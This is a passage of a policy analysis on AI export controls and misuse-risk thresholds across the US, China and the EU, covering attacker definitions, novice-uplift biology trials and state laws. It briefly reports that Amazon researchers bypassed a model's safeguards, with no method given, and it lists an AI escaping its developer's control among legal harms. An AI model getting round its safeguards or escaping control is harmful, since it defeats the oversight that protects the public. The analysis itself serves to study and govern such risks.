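Refusing an export achieves little if the buyer can get the same item from another country, so exporting countries have a reason to control the same things. In 1984 UN investigators confirmed that chemical weapons had been used in Iraq's war with Iran, and it emerged that Western companies had sold Iraq some of the ingredients. Australia invited other exporting countries to a first meeting in 1985. The Australia Group now has 42 member countries plus the EU, and keeps common lists of chemicals, pathogens and equipment. The Wassenaar Arrangement, which dates from 1996 and also has 42 members, keeps lists of conventional weapons and of dual-use goods such as sensors, computers and encryption. Neither is a treaty. Both make decisions by consensus, and China is not a member of either.

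In both groups, each member decides for itself whether to grant a licence. But a member of the Australia Group that refuses one tells the others, and any member that wants to approve essentially the same sale must first consult the member that refused it. The first country's assessment can therefore influence the second's decision, but the second may still approve the sale, perhaps because it knows the buyer better. Wassenaar members also report refusals, but they can approve a sale that another member refused and notify the others afterwards.

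The 20-litre limit for fermenters is in effect a capability threshold for a machine. Dozens of countries can share it because it only determines when an exporter may have to ask permission. Officials then use facts about the buyer to decide whether the sale is acceptable. The number still depends on assumptions about attackers. The Australia Group lowered it from 100 litres in 2002, when its members had begun to worry about terrorists as well as states.

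Members find it harder to agree on a list when they see one another as the threat. Russia belongs to the Wassenaar Arrangement, where any member can block a change, and members have adopted few substantial updates since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. Britain, the United States and several other members have instead introduced similar national controls on items such as quantum computers.

### The American order of June 2026

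The United States had no shared list to follow when it first used export controls to restrict access to an AI model. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of one model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of partners, for defensive cybersecurity. Three days later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on a single company without a general rule. According to *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, Anthropic needed a licence before giving either model to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States. It had 90 minutes to comply, according to another law firm, HSF Kramer (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check its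 users' nationality, so it blocked access for all users.

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way past Fable's safeguards. According to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, Lutnick warned that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models. Export controls typically target such services, but this order covered every foreigner. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the provision Lutnick cited concerns users from a defined set of countries. Lutnick also didn't explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. If Anthropic had been able to sort its users by nationality, the order would have cut off a hospital in Toronto but not a ransomware gang of American citizens.

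The two sides disagreed about how much the bypass mattered. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said it made a cyber weapon operable, according to the law professor Rozenshtein in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). Anthropic said the marginal risk was negligible, arguing in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that other public models could find the same flaws without any bypass. It later tested this and reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Every model Anthropic tested could also reproduce the one demonstration attack in Amazon's report.

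If those tests were sound, this bypass gave a Chinese intelligence officer nothing that a Chinese model didn't already offer. But Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, and the government had not published its own technical case. In a letter of 18 June, four members of the House of Representatives asked Lutnick for his evidence and asked whether his department had judged all models by the same standard (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

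The order's legal basis is also doubtful. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* notes that BIS has controlled encryption software for decades. But people who use Fable over the internet receive only its answers, not the model itself. Mayer Brown cites three BIS opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which hold that remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law was inadequate.

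Harvard Law Review expects the government to rely on distillation, in which a rival company asks a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. A similar argument could apply to ordinary programs, because skilled engineers can partly reconstruct source code from the version that runs on a computer. Yet the rules on releases to foreigners inside the United States exclude that version. Rozenshtein finds another argument more plausible. Export law covers information necessary to develop or use controlled items, and some of the model's answers might qualify. That would support a control on dangerous answers, but it would justify a ban on all foreign use only if Anthropic's filters couldn't reliably block those answers.

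The government lifted the restrictions in stages. On 26 June Lutnick allowed approved organisations and their foreign employees to use Mythos 5 without a licence, though he could change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The list had over 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). Fable 5 stayed restricted for four more days, although it had more safeguards. Lutnick presumably released Mythos first because he knew who would be using it, whereas an assessor who looked only at what each version would do for a user would have released Fable first.

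The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. By then the company had trained a filter that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases and had promised the government more early access to future models, but neither measure changed what the underlying model could do.

The shutdown also harmed users abroad. Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued the US government over its loss of access, and Axios reports that the shutdown weakened the cyber defences of American allies. An assessor who counts only prevented attacks would miss this harm, much of which fell on countries that had no say in the decision.

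The order also affected later releases. An executive order of 2 June had set up a voluntary review of new models and ruled out mandatory licensing. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, Adam Conner argues that the threat of export controls turned this review into licensing in practice. At the government's request, OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, and the administration cleared a broad launch in July. In October, Conner noted in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that the review framework was still unpublished and that outsiders could not tell whether it prevents companies from sharing models with other governments. If it does, a foreign regulator may have to accept or reject the American assessment without testing the model.

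### China's draft of October 2026

On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The draft would amend a catalogue of technologies that exporters may not send abroad, or may send only with a licence. This catalogue is separate from China's list of dual-use items. According to *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), a report in the state newspaper Global Times, the draft has 40 additions in all, 14 of them outright prohibitions. The 17 additions that don't concern AI are in solar power and biomedicine. The prohibitions would cover the core technologies of large models trained on sensitive national data, and of AI agents that serve national defence, core government functions or key information infrastructure.

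Those prohibitions seem to be mainly about protecting Chinese secrets, but the commerce ministry also cited misuse. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the ministry wants to keep control of systems that can write and modify malicious software on their own, which could threaten critical infrastructure. The controls would apply when a company deploys abroad a model that contains restricted technology, but not when people use a model through websites, apps, programming interfaces or online software services. Under the Chinese draft, a Chinese company would therefore not need a licence to let someone in Brazil question its chatbot, although an American company needed one in June.

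Treating online access more leniently makes some sense for preventing misuse, since the developer can still monitor users and close their accounts. But a foreign criminal could still ask a Chinese model for malicious code through its website, and only the developer's own safeguards could prevent the model from complying. The exemption could also allow companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba to keep expanding abroad. According to AsiaOne, Chinese officials had earlier discussed limiting foreign access to the country's most advanced models, but the draft would not restrict online access.

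China's draft doesn't cover technology that is already public through open-source releases or academic papers. American rules make a similar exception for widely distributed software. In both cases a control would come too late, because anyone who wants the technology can already get it. China would also simplify licensing for new open-source exports, which is harder to reconcile with its concern about malicious software. A licence normally depends on the recipient, but anyone can download an open-weight model, so officials can't check the end user or the end use. They have to judge the model itself, much as an AI company does when it applies a capability threshold.

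The public consultation on the draft closed on 15 November, and exporters have had to register certain transfers since the day of publication. The draft covers transfers abroad, and separate safety frameworks apply to AI inside China.

### Preventing misuse or competing with rivals

Critics object that governments use these controls to protect their own industries and hold back competitors. The Chinese draft gives this objection some support, because 12 of its 40 additions concern solar power, which China leads the world in and which is unlikely to be used as a weapon. China first added AI to the catalogue in August 2020. According to the law firm Clifford Chance, the additions included technology for recommending content to users and came three weeks after an executive order by President Trump. That order targeted TikTok, which depends on such technology. Mayer Brown (2025) observed that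 China's October 2025 controls, which covered rare earths among other things, included many commercial items "without reference to their national security applications".

American controls face the same objection. In January 2025 the chipmaker Nvidia criticized President Biden's planned limits on AI chip exports, which the Trump administration later rescinded. According to Global Times (2025), Nvidia said that the rules were only disguised as a measure against China and would do nothing for American security. Nvidia's opinion proves little because it stood to lose sales, but the government's own conduct is better evidence. In August 2025 Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from certain chip sales to China in return for licences. If the chips were too dangerous for the Chinese army to have, this payment did not reduce the danger.

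The two governments have also responded to each other's controls. Cui recounts in *Chinese Top Trade Expert* that BIS extended the Entity List's restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones on 29 September 2025, and that China announced new controls ten days later. Both sides then suspended these measures for a year as part of a trade truce. The danger of misuse is unlikely to have risen and fallen on the same timetable.

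Both governments reject the charge. China's commerce ministry says that the 2026 revision is routine and not directed at any particular country, and that most AI technology will remain freely exportable, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026). An earlier revision did shorten the catalogue from 164 items to 134 (Covington, 2023). The American government says its November rule is meant to stop customers from getting round existing restrictions through data centres in third countries, while still promoting American technology for legitimate trade, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

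The American reply is reasonable as far as it goes, since a ban on shipping chips to a company achieves little if the company can rent the same chips in Malaysia. But a government can restrict advanced computing both because it fears a rival's army and because it wants its own companies to win, and these motives are hard to separate. A third country that wants to use the assessment needs to separate them. Officials in Nairobi can't judge how dangerous a solar technology is from the fact that China restricts it, or assume that online access is safe for Kenya because China exempts it.

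Shared lists offer some protection against this because several governments with competing industries have to agree on each entry, and any exporter can check a product against the published text. Lutnick's order named two products of one company and set no general level of ability that would require a licence, so neither Google nor a foreign regulator could use it to tell whether Google's models needed one. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could publish a control with technical parameters once it has identified them. Other governments could then adopt the same parameters, as they did for fermenters, and make their own decisions about users. Officials can feasibly make such decisions for the hundred or so organisations approved to use Mythos 5, but not for each of the hundreds of millions of people who use a public chatbot. For those people, they would have to rely on nationality or on the model's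 safeguards.

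## The United States: company thresholds built around the novice attacker

Most users of a public chatbot face only the safeguards its developer chose. To decide how strong those safeguards must be, American developers imagine an attacker and test how much the model would help that person. For biological weapons, they usually start with a novice, someone with a basic scientific education who has never made a weapon and has no government support. The companies chose this attacker in their own voluntary policies. California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws about such policies, but they leave the choice of attacker to the companies.

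### How companies describe the attacker

Zhang collected every description of an attacker in the safety policies that twelve developers had published by 21 April 2026. Nine of the twelve are American or belong to an American company. The table gives their wording, with Anthropic's updated because it has since changed its policy.

| Developer | CBRN weapons | Cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | "a non-subject matter expert" | someone with an undergraduate's understanding of hacking |
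| Anthropic | people with "basic technical backgrounds"; for new kinds of weapon, a well-resourced team | no threshold |
| Google DeepMind | "low to medium resourced actors" | "well-resourced state actors" |
| Magic | a non-expert or an expert | a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing |
| Meta | several tiers, from small cells of low or moderate skill to well-resourced groups of high skill | no attacker; a comparison with teams of human experts |
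| Microsoft | people with a science degree; people with a relevant PhD | from "low-skilled" to "well-resourced and expert" |
| OpenAI | "novice" actors; experts | "unilateral actors"; "professional hackers" |
| Nvidia, xAI | none | none |

Zhang worked from version 3.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, whose example of an attacker seeking a new kind of weapon was a moderately resourced team with expert backing. Anthropic revised that threshold on 26 May 2026, and version 3.4 of the policy (2026) took effect on 8 July. The company's *System Card* (2026), the safety report published with Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, gives the current definitions. A model reaches the lower threshold, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to make and use a known chemical or biological weapon. It reaches the higher one, CB-2, if a well-resourced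 team could use it in place of one of the few world-leading specialists whom the team would otherwise have to recruit.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels, High and Critical. A model is High in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, and a novice is "anyone with a basic relevant technical background". OpenAI measures this help against what the same person could do with unlimited access to the tools of 2021. This baseline is stricter than one based on marginal risk, because it ignores what other AI models have made available since then. It also overstates what novices can access in many countries, where journals are expensive and internet connections are slow, so a model may help people there more than OpenAI's measurements show.

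*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 text, also points out that OpenAI does not specify whether a model must enable 0.01% of novices or all of them to meet the threshold. If a country has a million such novices, 0.01% is a hundred people. The police might reasonably hope that none of those hundred wants to make a weapon, but they could not hope the same of all million.

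Google DeepMind also uses its description of the attacker to judge how well it must guard a model against theft. The company argues that the people who would gain most from help with CBRN weapons are probably less able to steal the model than a cybercrime syndicate. This argument would not hold for an extremist group that could hire such a syndicate, and how easily a group can do that depends on where it operates.

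The companies agree much less about who the attacker is when it comes to cyberattacks. OpenAI's High threshold for cyber capability does not specify an attacker. A model reaches it if it can automate either whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets" or the discovery and use of serious software flaws. The definition therefore depends on how well the victims protect themselves. A model that falls short of the threshold against a better-protected bank in New York might easily take over the network of a provincial hospital with unpatched computers.

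### What the descriptions leave out

Zhang proposes that developers describe every attacker by six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Magic's description of a computer science undergraduate specifies three of these. Most of the other descriptions in the table specify one or two, and terms such as "low-skilled" and "well-resourced" are undefined. Testers need these details to decide how many attempts to allow a model. If an attacker has plenty of time and money, it makes sense to count a success when one try in a hundred works, but five tries may be more realistic for an attacker in a hurry.

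The attacker's country is not one of the six attributes. Laboratory access could count as infrastructure, and Meta promises in its policy to consider access to restricted materials and laboratory facilities, although it mentions only skill and resources in its tiers. Local law hardly appears. The closest thing in Zhang's survey is a phrase in Anthropic's version 3.1 about attackers "not bound by a credible governance regime", and Anthropic did not name the places or groups it meant.

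Suppose two biology graduates, one in Boston and one in Nairobi, have the same marks, the same savings and a year to spare. All nine American policies would treat them as the same attacker. The one in Boston can buy second-hand equipment nearby and have reagents delivered the next day, but many of the suppliers check their customers. The one in Nairobi may wait weeks for imported reagents and pay more for them, but may also deal with a supplier who doesn't check customers. It isn't obvious which graduate is more likely to succeed.

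The second draft of NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, published in January 2025, advises developers to work out who might misuse a model and how, to measure the risk, and to manage it before release. This federal guidance is voluntary and doesn't ask for a separate profile of attackers in each country where people will use the model.

### Two trials with novices

The best evidence about novices comes from trials that give some of them a model and the rest only the internet. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes one such trial, run in a physical laboratory between June and August 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use language models and 76 to use the internet alone. Both groups worked on five tasks, including growing cells in culture and assembling DNA, that together resemble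 the steps for rebuilding a virus from its genetic sequence.

The participants were beginners. On a questionnaire that scored laboratory experience from 0 to 30, the two groups averaged 4.3 and 4.6. Most of those points came from pipetting. For cell culture, both groups averaged 0.4 out of 6.

The main measure was how many people completed the core sequence of tasks. Four people (5.2%) did so in the group with models, and five (6.6%) in the internet group. The models looked more useful on individual tasks, where the group with models did better on four of the five. The widest gap was in cell culture, where 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without, although chance could explain that difference. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Participants with models also probably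 got further through the intermediate steps.

The trial shows that a person with a mid-2025 model and no training was still very unlikely to complete this work in a summer. It doesn't show that models are useless to novices, because so few people finished that even ten finishers in the model group, against five in the other, would have been hard to distinguish from chance.

The other trial, reported in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Calvin Zhang and colleagues, 2026), took place entirely on computers. It was a joint project of Scale AI, SecureBio, Oxford and Berkeley. Novices worked on eight sets of problems relevant to biosecurity, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Some could use several leading models, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and the others had only the internet. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95%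 confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87).

Experts using only the internet had also answered four of the problem sets, and the novices with models did better than them on three. The models alone often did better than the novices using them, so many novices were getting less out of the models than they could have. This suggests that uplift will grow as people learn to use the tools, even if the tools don't improve.

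The two results are compatible because the computer trial tested knowledge but not hands-on skill. An assessor who looked only at the computer trial would overestimate what a novice can do in a laboratory, but that trial shows how quickly the knowledge barrier has fallen, which the laboratory trial does not.

Both trials also used models that are now well over a year old, and newer ones are much stronger. On a test of practical virology knowledge that includes images, Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58, while human experts averaged 0.22. We can't tell from that score how the 77 novices would have done with Mythos 5.1, so the laboratory result is a poor guide to the present and should count for less with each new model.

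"Four times as accurate" is also a hard figure for a regulator to use. A rise in accuracy from 5% to 21% and a rise from 20% to 83% are both roughly fourfold, but the model adds 16 percentage points in the first case and 63 in the second. The number of additional people who get the answer right is therefore about four times as large in the second case.

### Reweighting the laboratory result

The cell culture task illustrates how a regulator could apply the reweighting formula to a real trial. Novices gained 13.5 points, from 55.3% to 68.8%. The trial has no figures for trained biologists, so suppose that 95% of them would succeed without a model and 97% with one, a gain of 2 points. Suppose also that novices make up 90% of plausible attackers in country A and 30% in country B. The biologists' success rates and the novices' shares are invented.

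| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of novices among attackers | 90% | 30% |
| Success without a model | 59.3% | 83.1% |
| Success with a model | 71.6% | 88.5% |
| Added by the model | 12.4 points | 5.5 points |

The model raises an attacker's chance of success more than twice as much in country A as in country B. If the limit on that increase were 10 points, a regulator in A would reject the model and a regulator in B would accept it. Yet an attacker in B is more likely to succeed at this task with or without the model, because so many attackers there are already trained. B's government would be wrong to conclude from the smaller increase that its biological risk is low.

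The comparison is also less certain than the table suggests. With groups this small, the 95% interval for the novices' gain is roughly −2 to 29 points by a simple calculation. That range implies a gain of about −2 to 26 points in country A and about 1 to 10 in country B. The trial is therefore too small to show whether country A is above or below the limit. Better figures on who the attackers are would not change that, so the regulator in A would learn more from a larger trial.

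### Laboratories and suppliers outside the trial

Reweighting changes the mix of people but not the laboratory conditions. Hong and colleagues' participants were given a working laboratory, whereas an attacker has to find, equip and hide one. How difficult this is varies from country to country for reasons that have nothing to do with the model.

Poorer equipment could change the model's effect in either direction. Cell culture normally needs a sterile cabinet, an incubator that controls carbon dioxide, and freezers that stay cold through a power cut. A graduate with none of these would gain little from good instructions for using them, so the model's contribution may fall towards zero. But a model may be most useful to someone who has to improvise, by suggesting a substitute for a missing reagent or explaining why a makeshift incubator keeps killing the cells. Everyone in the trial used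 the same facilities, so somebody would have to repeat it in a modestly equipped laboratory to find out which effect occurs.

Countries also differ in language, and Anthropic notes that the quality of Claude's output varies with it. A novice who works in Swahili may therefore get weaker help than one who works in English, although a determined person could translate. Uplift depends just as much on what the novice could find without the model, and the internet has far more about laboratory technique in English than in most other languages. If a model tells someone in Kisumu in clear Swahili what an English speaker could already find with a search engine, it provides more uplift to the person in Kisumu, even though the answer is no better.

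Only one part of the American evidence involves DNA suppliers. Anthropic has used a test in which the model tries to design DNA fragments that pass a supplier's screening and then assemble into a dangerous virus. Mythos 5.1 met all the criteria for one of ten pathogens, while Anthropic's threshold for even a low level of concern was all ten. This result may reassure a country whose suppliers screen their orders. Where suppliers don't screen, the model's failure gives no protection, because an attacker can order the sequence without disguising it. Anthropic intends to drop the test because it doubts that a high score means the DNA would work in a living cell.

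### Recent threshold decisions

Since June 2026, Anthropic has repeatedly treated new models as having reached CB-1 but judged that they had not reached CB-2. For Mythos 5, which the Commerce Department briefly restricted in June, Anthropic called the CB-2 decision "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It thought that Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers without safeguards in place.

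The fullest published evidence concerns Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic released on 1 September. The model scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology exercises, above the 0.80 that Anthropic considers notable. Anthropic concluded only that the model "may" cross CB-1, and applied the matching safeguards as a precaution. It assumed that a novice could get dangerous help from the model, but has not shown that any novice can make a weapon with it.

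Anthropic relied mostly on expert judgement to assess CB-2. Specialists in biological and chemical defence used the model to plan catastrophic attacks and rated its help from 0 to 4, where 4 means insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert. The biologists' median rating was 2, which means the help saves an expert meaningful time. Two chemists rated the model's help as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist's, and a third gave it 0. No expert has yet given any Anthropic model a 4.

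A separate exercise used a defensive problem as a stand-in for an offensive one. Teams that paired biologists with experts in using language models had 16 hours to plan how to protect crops from an imaginary engineered fungus. The two teams with plant disease specialists scored slightly higher than the three without, but the graders couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of team apart, and the best team of generalists beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Seven of the nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model. The model still made errors of scale and guessed at doses. Users who knew enough to challenge it caught more of these errors, which is somewhat reassuring because novices are the least able to catch them.

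Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September. Its *System Card* (2026) for the model records only modest differences from Mythos 5.1, with several of the same weaknesses, and the decision was the same. Mythos 5.2 followed on 9 November. According to the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, graders estimated that the work teams did with the model in 16 hours would have taken 15 working days without it, compared with 8.4 days for Opus 5.5. But no team's plan scored higher than 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

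Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 is below CB-2, but he objects that Anthropic has not specified what result would have put it above. He also doubts that this method would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability. *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside analysis of the Mythos 5.1 decision, says that most of the case rests on the model's failures in exercises with human experts, and that others cannot easily check the results of those exercises. A foreign regulator would also have this difficulty. It can read that the model lacks strategic judgement, but it can't tell how close the model came to the threshold.

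How CB-2 applies also depends on the country, though this isn't obvious from its wording. The threshold concerns *scarce* expertise, and one of the tests behind it compares the model with 57 people from the leading edge of the American labour market for machine learning in biology. A wealthy group in the United States can find competent virologists, so only a world-leading one is hard to replace. In a country with a handful of virologists, a group may lack even a competent one, and Mythos 5.1 may already be good enough to fill that role. This argument is weaker for a well-resourced group, which could hire abroad, but recruiting foreigners for a weapons project takes time and attracts attention.

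Anthropic also applied its expanded biological safeguards to these models despite the verdict "below CB-2". *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* observes that developers now make many of their real decisions in this grey area below a threshold, and proposes warning levels tied to particular bottlenecks in making a weapon. A regulator abroad who adopted the verdict without the safeguards would be accepting a risk that Anthropic chose to avoid.

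Users in other countries notice these decisions mainly through which version of a model they can get. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), everyone can use the safeguarded Fable 5.2, but organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research have to apply for access to Mythos 5.2. For a virology laboratory in Nairobi, access therefore depends on whether Anthropic's staff can verify it remotely, much as a veterinary institute depends on an American DNA supplier's judgement.

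In the most notable cybersecurity decision, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out a Critical rating for a new model, after rating earlier ones, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High. A model at the Critical level could, among other things, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. The skill of the person instructing it would matter much less, so describing attackers mainly by their skill would be much less useful. Differences in risk between countries would then depend more on how many people want to attack and how well their victims can recover.

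### Fifty people or a billion dollars

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since January 2026. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a CBRN weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

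This definition doesn't specify who receives the expert-level help, so it covers both novices and state laboratories. For cyberattacks, it is narrower than the companies' policies. A criminal who directs a model step by step through a ransomware attack is exercising human oversight, so the attack would seem to fall outside the definition however much damage it does. The law also excludes information that anyone can find in a similar form from a source other than an AI model. A developer can therefore cite a textbook as evidence that information is already available, but not a rival's chatbot, which was the comparison Anthropic made in its dispute with the Commerce Department.

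The law requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risk and what thresholds they use. It does not set a level of acceptable risk, so a company that follows its framework but misjudges the risk has not broken this requirement. These developers must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

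New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and uses the same limits of 50 people and $1 billion. The legislature's original 2025 bill set the first limit at 100 people. Later changes lowered it to 50 and brought the law closer to California's. Large developers will have 72 hours to report an incident. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Illinois passed a similar law, SB 315, in 2026. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. The audits could make the companies' findings easier for foreign regulators to trust, since someone other than the developer will have looked at the evidence. But an auditor who checks whether a company tested how much its model helps novices, as its framework promised, has no reason to ask whether novices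 are the right attackers to worry about in Kenya.

Companies have begun to use the American definition beyond the United States. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers both catastrophic risks under the Californian law and systemic risks under the EU's AI Act. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that OpenAI defines the combined category by more than 50 deaths or more than $1 billion in property damage. A figure that Californian legislators chose for California may therefore shape which risks a company looks for on behalf of users elsewhere.

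A billion dollars is about 0.003% of annual American output. It is almost 0.8% of Kenya's, which is roughly $130 billion. The same share of American output would be about $230 billion. An attack could therefore cause a national crisis in Kenya while remaining well below the $1 billion threshold. Property is also cheaper in poorer countries, so the same physical destruction counts as less damage in dollars. If an attack ruined the equipment of a hundred hospitals, the damage might exceed $1 billion in California but fall far short of it in Kenya, even though Kenyan patients would have fewer other hospitals to go to.

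Much of the harm from a cyberattack isn't property damage. In 2022 the Conti ransomware gang disabled Costa Rica's tax and customs systems, and the president declared a national emergency. Trade stalled and the government paid some of its teachers late. Those losses were serious for a small country, but a lawyer would have trouble describing most of them as property damage.

Adjusting the figure for each country is difficult because the result depends on the measure used. Kenya's equivalent of $1 billion would be about $4 million if scaled by the size of the economy, which is little more than the damage from a large warehouse fire. It would be about $26 million if scaled by income per person. Legislators can also argue that developers need a single figure they can apply without knowing where an attack will happen, and that the figure only triggers planning and reporting.

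The limit of 50 people applies more easily in other countries, because nothing in the definition requires the victims to live in California, so a Kenyan counts the same as a Californian. But whether an attack reaches that limit depends on local medical care. The same release of a treatable bacterium might seriously injure 30 people in a city where doctors recognise it within a day, and several hundred in a city where they take a week.

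## The European Union: risk limits set by the provider for 27 countries

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce what it calls systemic risk. The Act has no figure like California's 50 victims or $1 billion, and developers decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable. A voluntary Code of Practice, which the European Commission released in July 2025, describes how to do this. Each company makes one assessment for the whole EU, although the 27 member countries differ in their attackers, police and hospitals.

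### Systemic risk and the Union market

The EU AI Act's *Article 3* defines a systemic risk as one specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must have "a significant impact on the Union market", either because many people use the model or because of its effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through the products that other companies build on the model. The examples in *Recital 110* include major accidents and disruptions of critical sectors.

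Because the definition compares a model with the most advanced ones, what counts as a systemic risk changes as the technology improves. A model that can help a novice make a weapon in 2026 may be far behind the most advanced models by 2028. Its risks would then arguably no longer be systemic, even though it would help the novice just as much.

The reference to the Union market affects which harms outside Europe a company has to assess. If a model helps someone release a pathogen in Nairobi, the company should have assessed that risk even if nobody in Europe falls ill, because someone could use the same capability in Lyon. Most serious misuse risks could likewise occur in Europe, but some harm can hardly occur there. Millions of Kenyans pay their bills through the mobile money service M-Pesa, and a model that made M-Pesa accounts easy to rob could do great damage in Kenya without much effect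 on the Union market. The same is true of a model unusually good at misleading voters in Swahili. Article 1 of the EU AI Act describes the law's purpose as protection against harmful effects "in the Union", so a company could reasonably leave such risks out. It may still include them, but the Commission would have trouble fining a company that didn't.

### A threshold in computing power

The Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if training it took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single calculations, such as an addition or a multiplication). Ten thousand Nvidia H100 chips, each performing a realistic 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, would reach the threshold in 10²⁵ ÷ (10⁴ × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

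Developers can calculate this number before testing anything, and models trained with more computing power tend to be more capable. But in the expected-harm formula, it affects only P, the attacker's chance of success, and only loosely. Two developers could use the same amount of computing even if only one of them removed virology papers from the training data. The number also doesn't measure how many people want to attack, what they could do without the model, or how quickly their victims would recover. Like the 20-litre limit for fermenters, it only determines who has to go through an assessment.

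The experts who led the drafting of the Code doubt that it will work even this well for long. In the statement accompanying the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they say they wrote the chapter for about 5 to 15 companies. They cite estimates that hundreds of models will pass 10²⁵ operations within a few years, and ask the Commission to consider updating the threshold and adding criteria based on capability.

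### From scenarios to a decision

The chapter applies to companies that sign the Code, and others must comply with the Act another way. Suppose a signatory is about to release a model and wants to know whether criminals could use it for ransomware attacks on hospitals.

The first step is to identify risks. Every signatory's list includes four: CBRN attacks or accidents, large-scale cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control over a model. The company must also look for others. The definitions of the first two include "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors" and significantly increasing the damage they can do. This wording covers both novices and experts but doesn't describe either group.

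The company then writes **scenarios**, such as a gang of five using the model to find its way through a hospital's network. The company chooses how many to write and how detailed to make them.

To analyse the risk, the company gathers information that doesn't depend on the model, such as records of past attacks, and tests what the model can do. Testers must get at least as much out of the model as the attackers in the scenario could, so assumptions about the attackers' skill can change the test results as well as their interpretation. The company also works out how an attack would unfold and estimates the probability and severity of harm. These estimates may be percentages and sums in euros, or just a single word such as "moderate".

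The company then compares the model with the **risk tiers** in its safety framework. For the four listed risks, these tiers must be "defined in terms of model capabilities", though a company may add estimates of risk. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached. A signatory therefore needs a cyber tier in its European framework even if, like Anthropic, it has no cyber threshold in its voluntary policy.

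Finally, the company adds a safety margin and decides whether the risk is acceptable. If it is, the company can release the model. Otherwise, it must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and repeat the assessment.

Signatories have to estimate the risk and explain how their tiers keep it acceptable, but they don't have to derive the tiers from a stated level of harm, which Koessler and colleagues recommended. A foreign regulator who reads that a model is below a tier may therefore be unable to tell what likelihood of harm even in Europe the tier stands for.

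### Who decides what is acceptable

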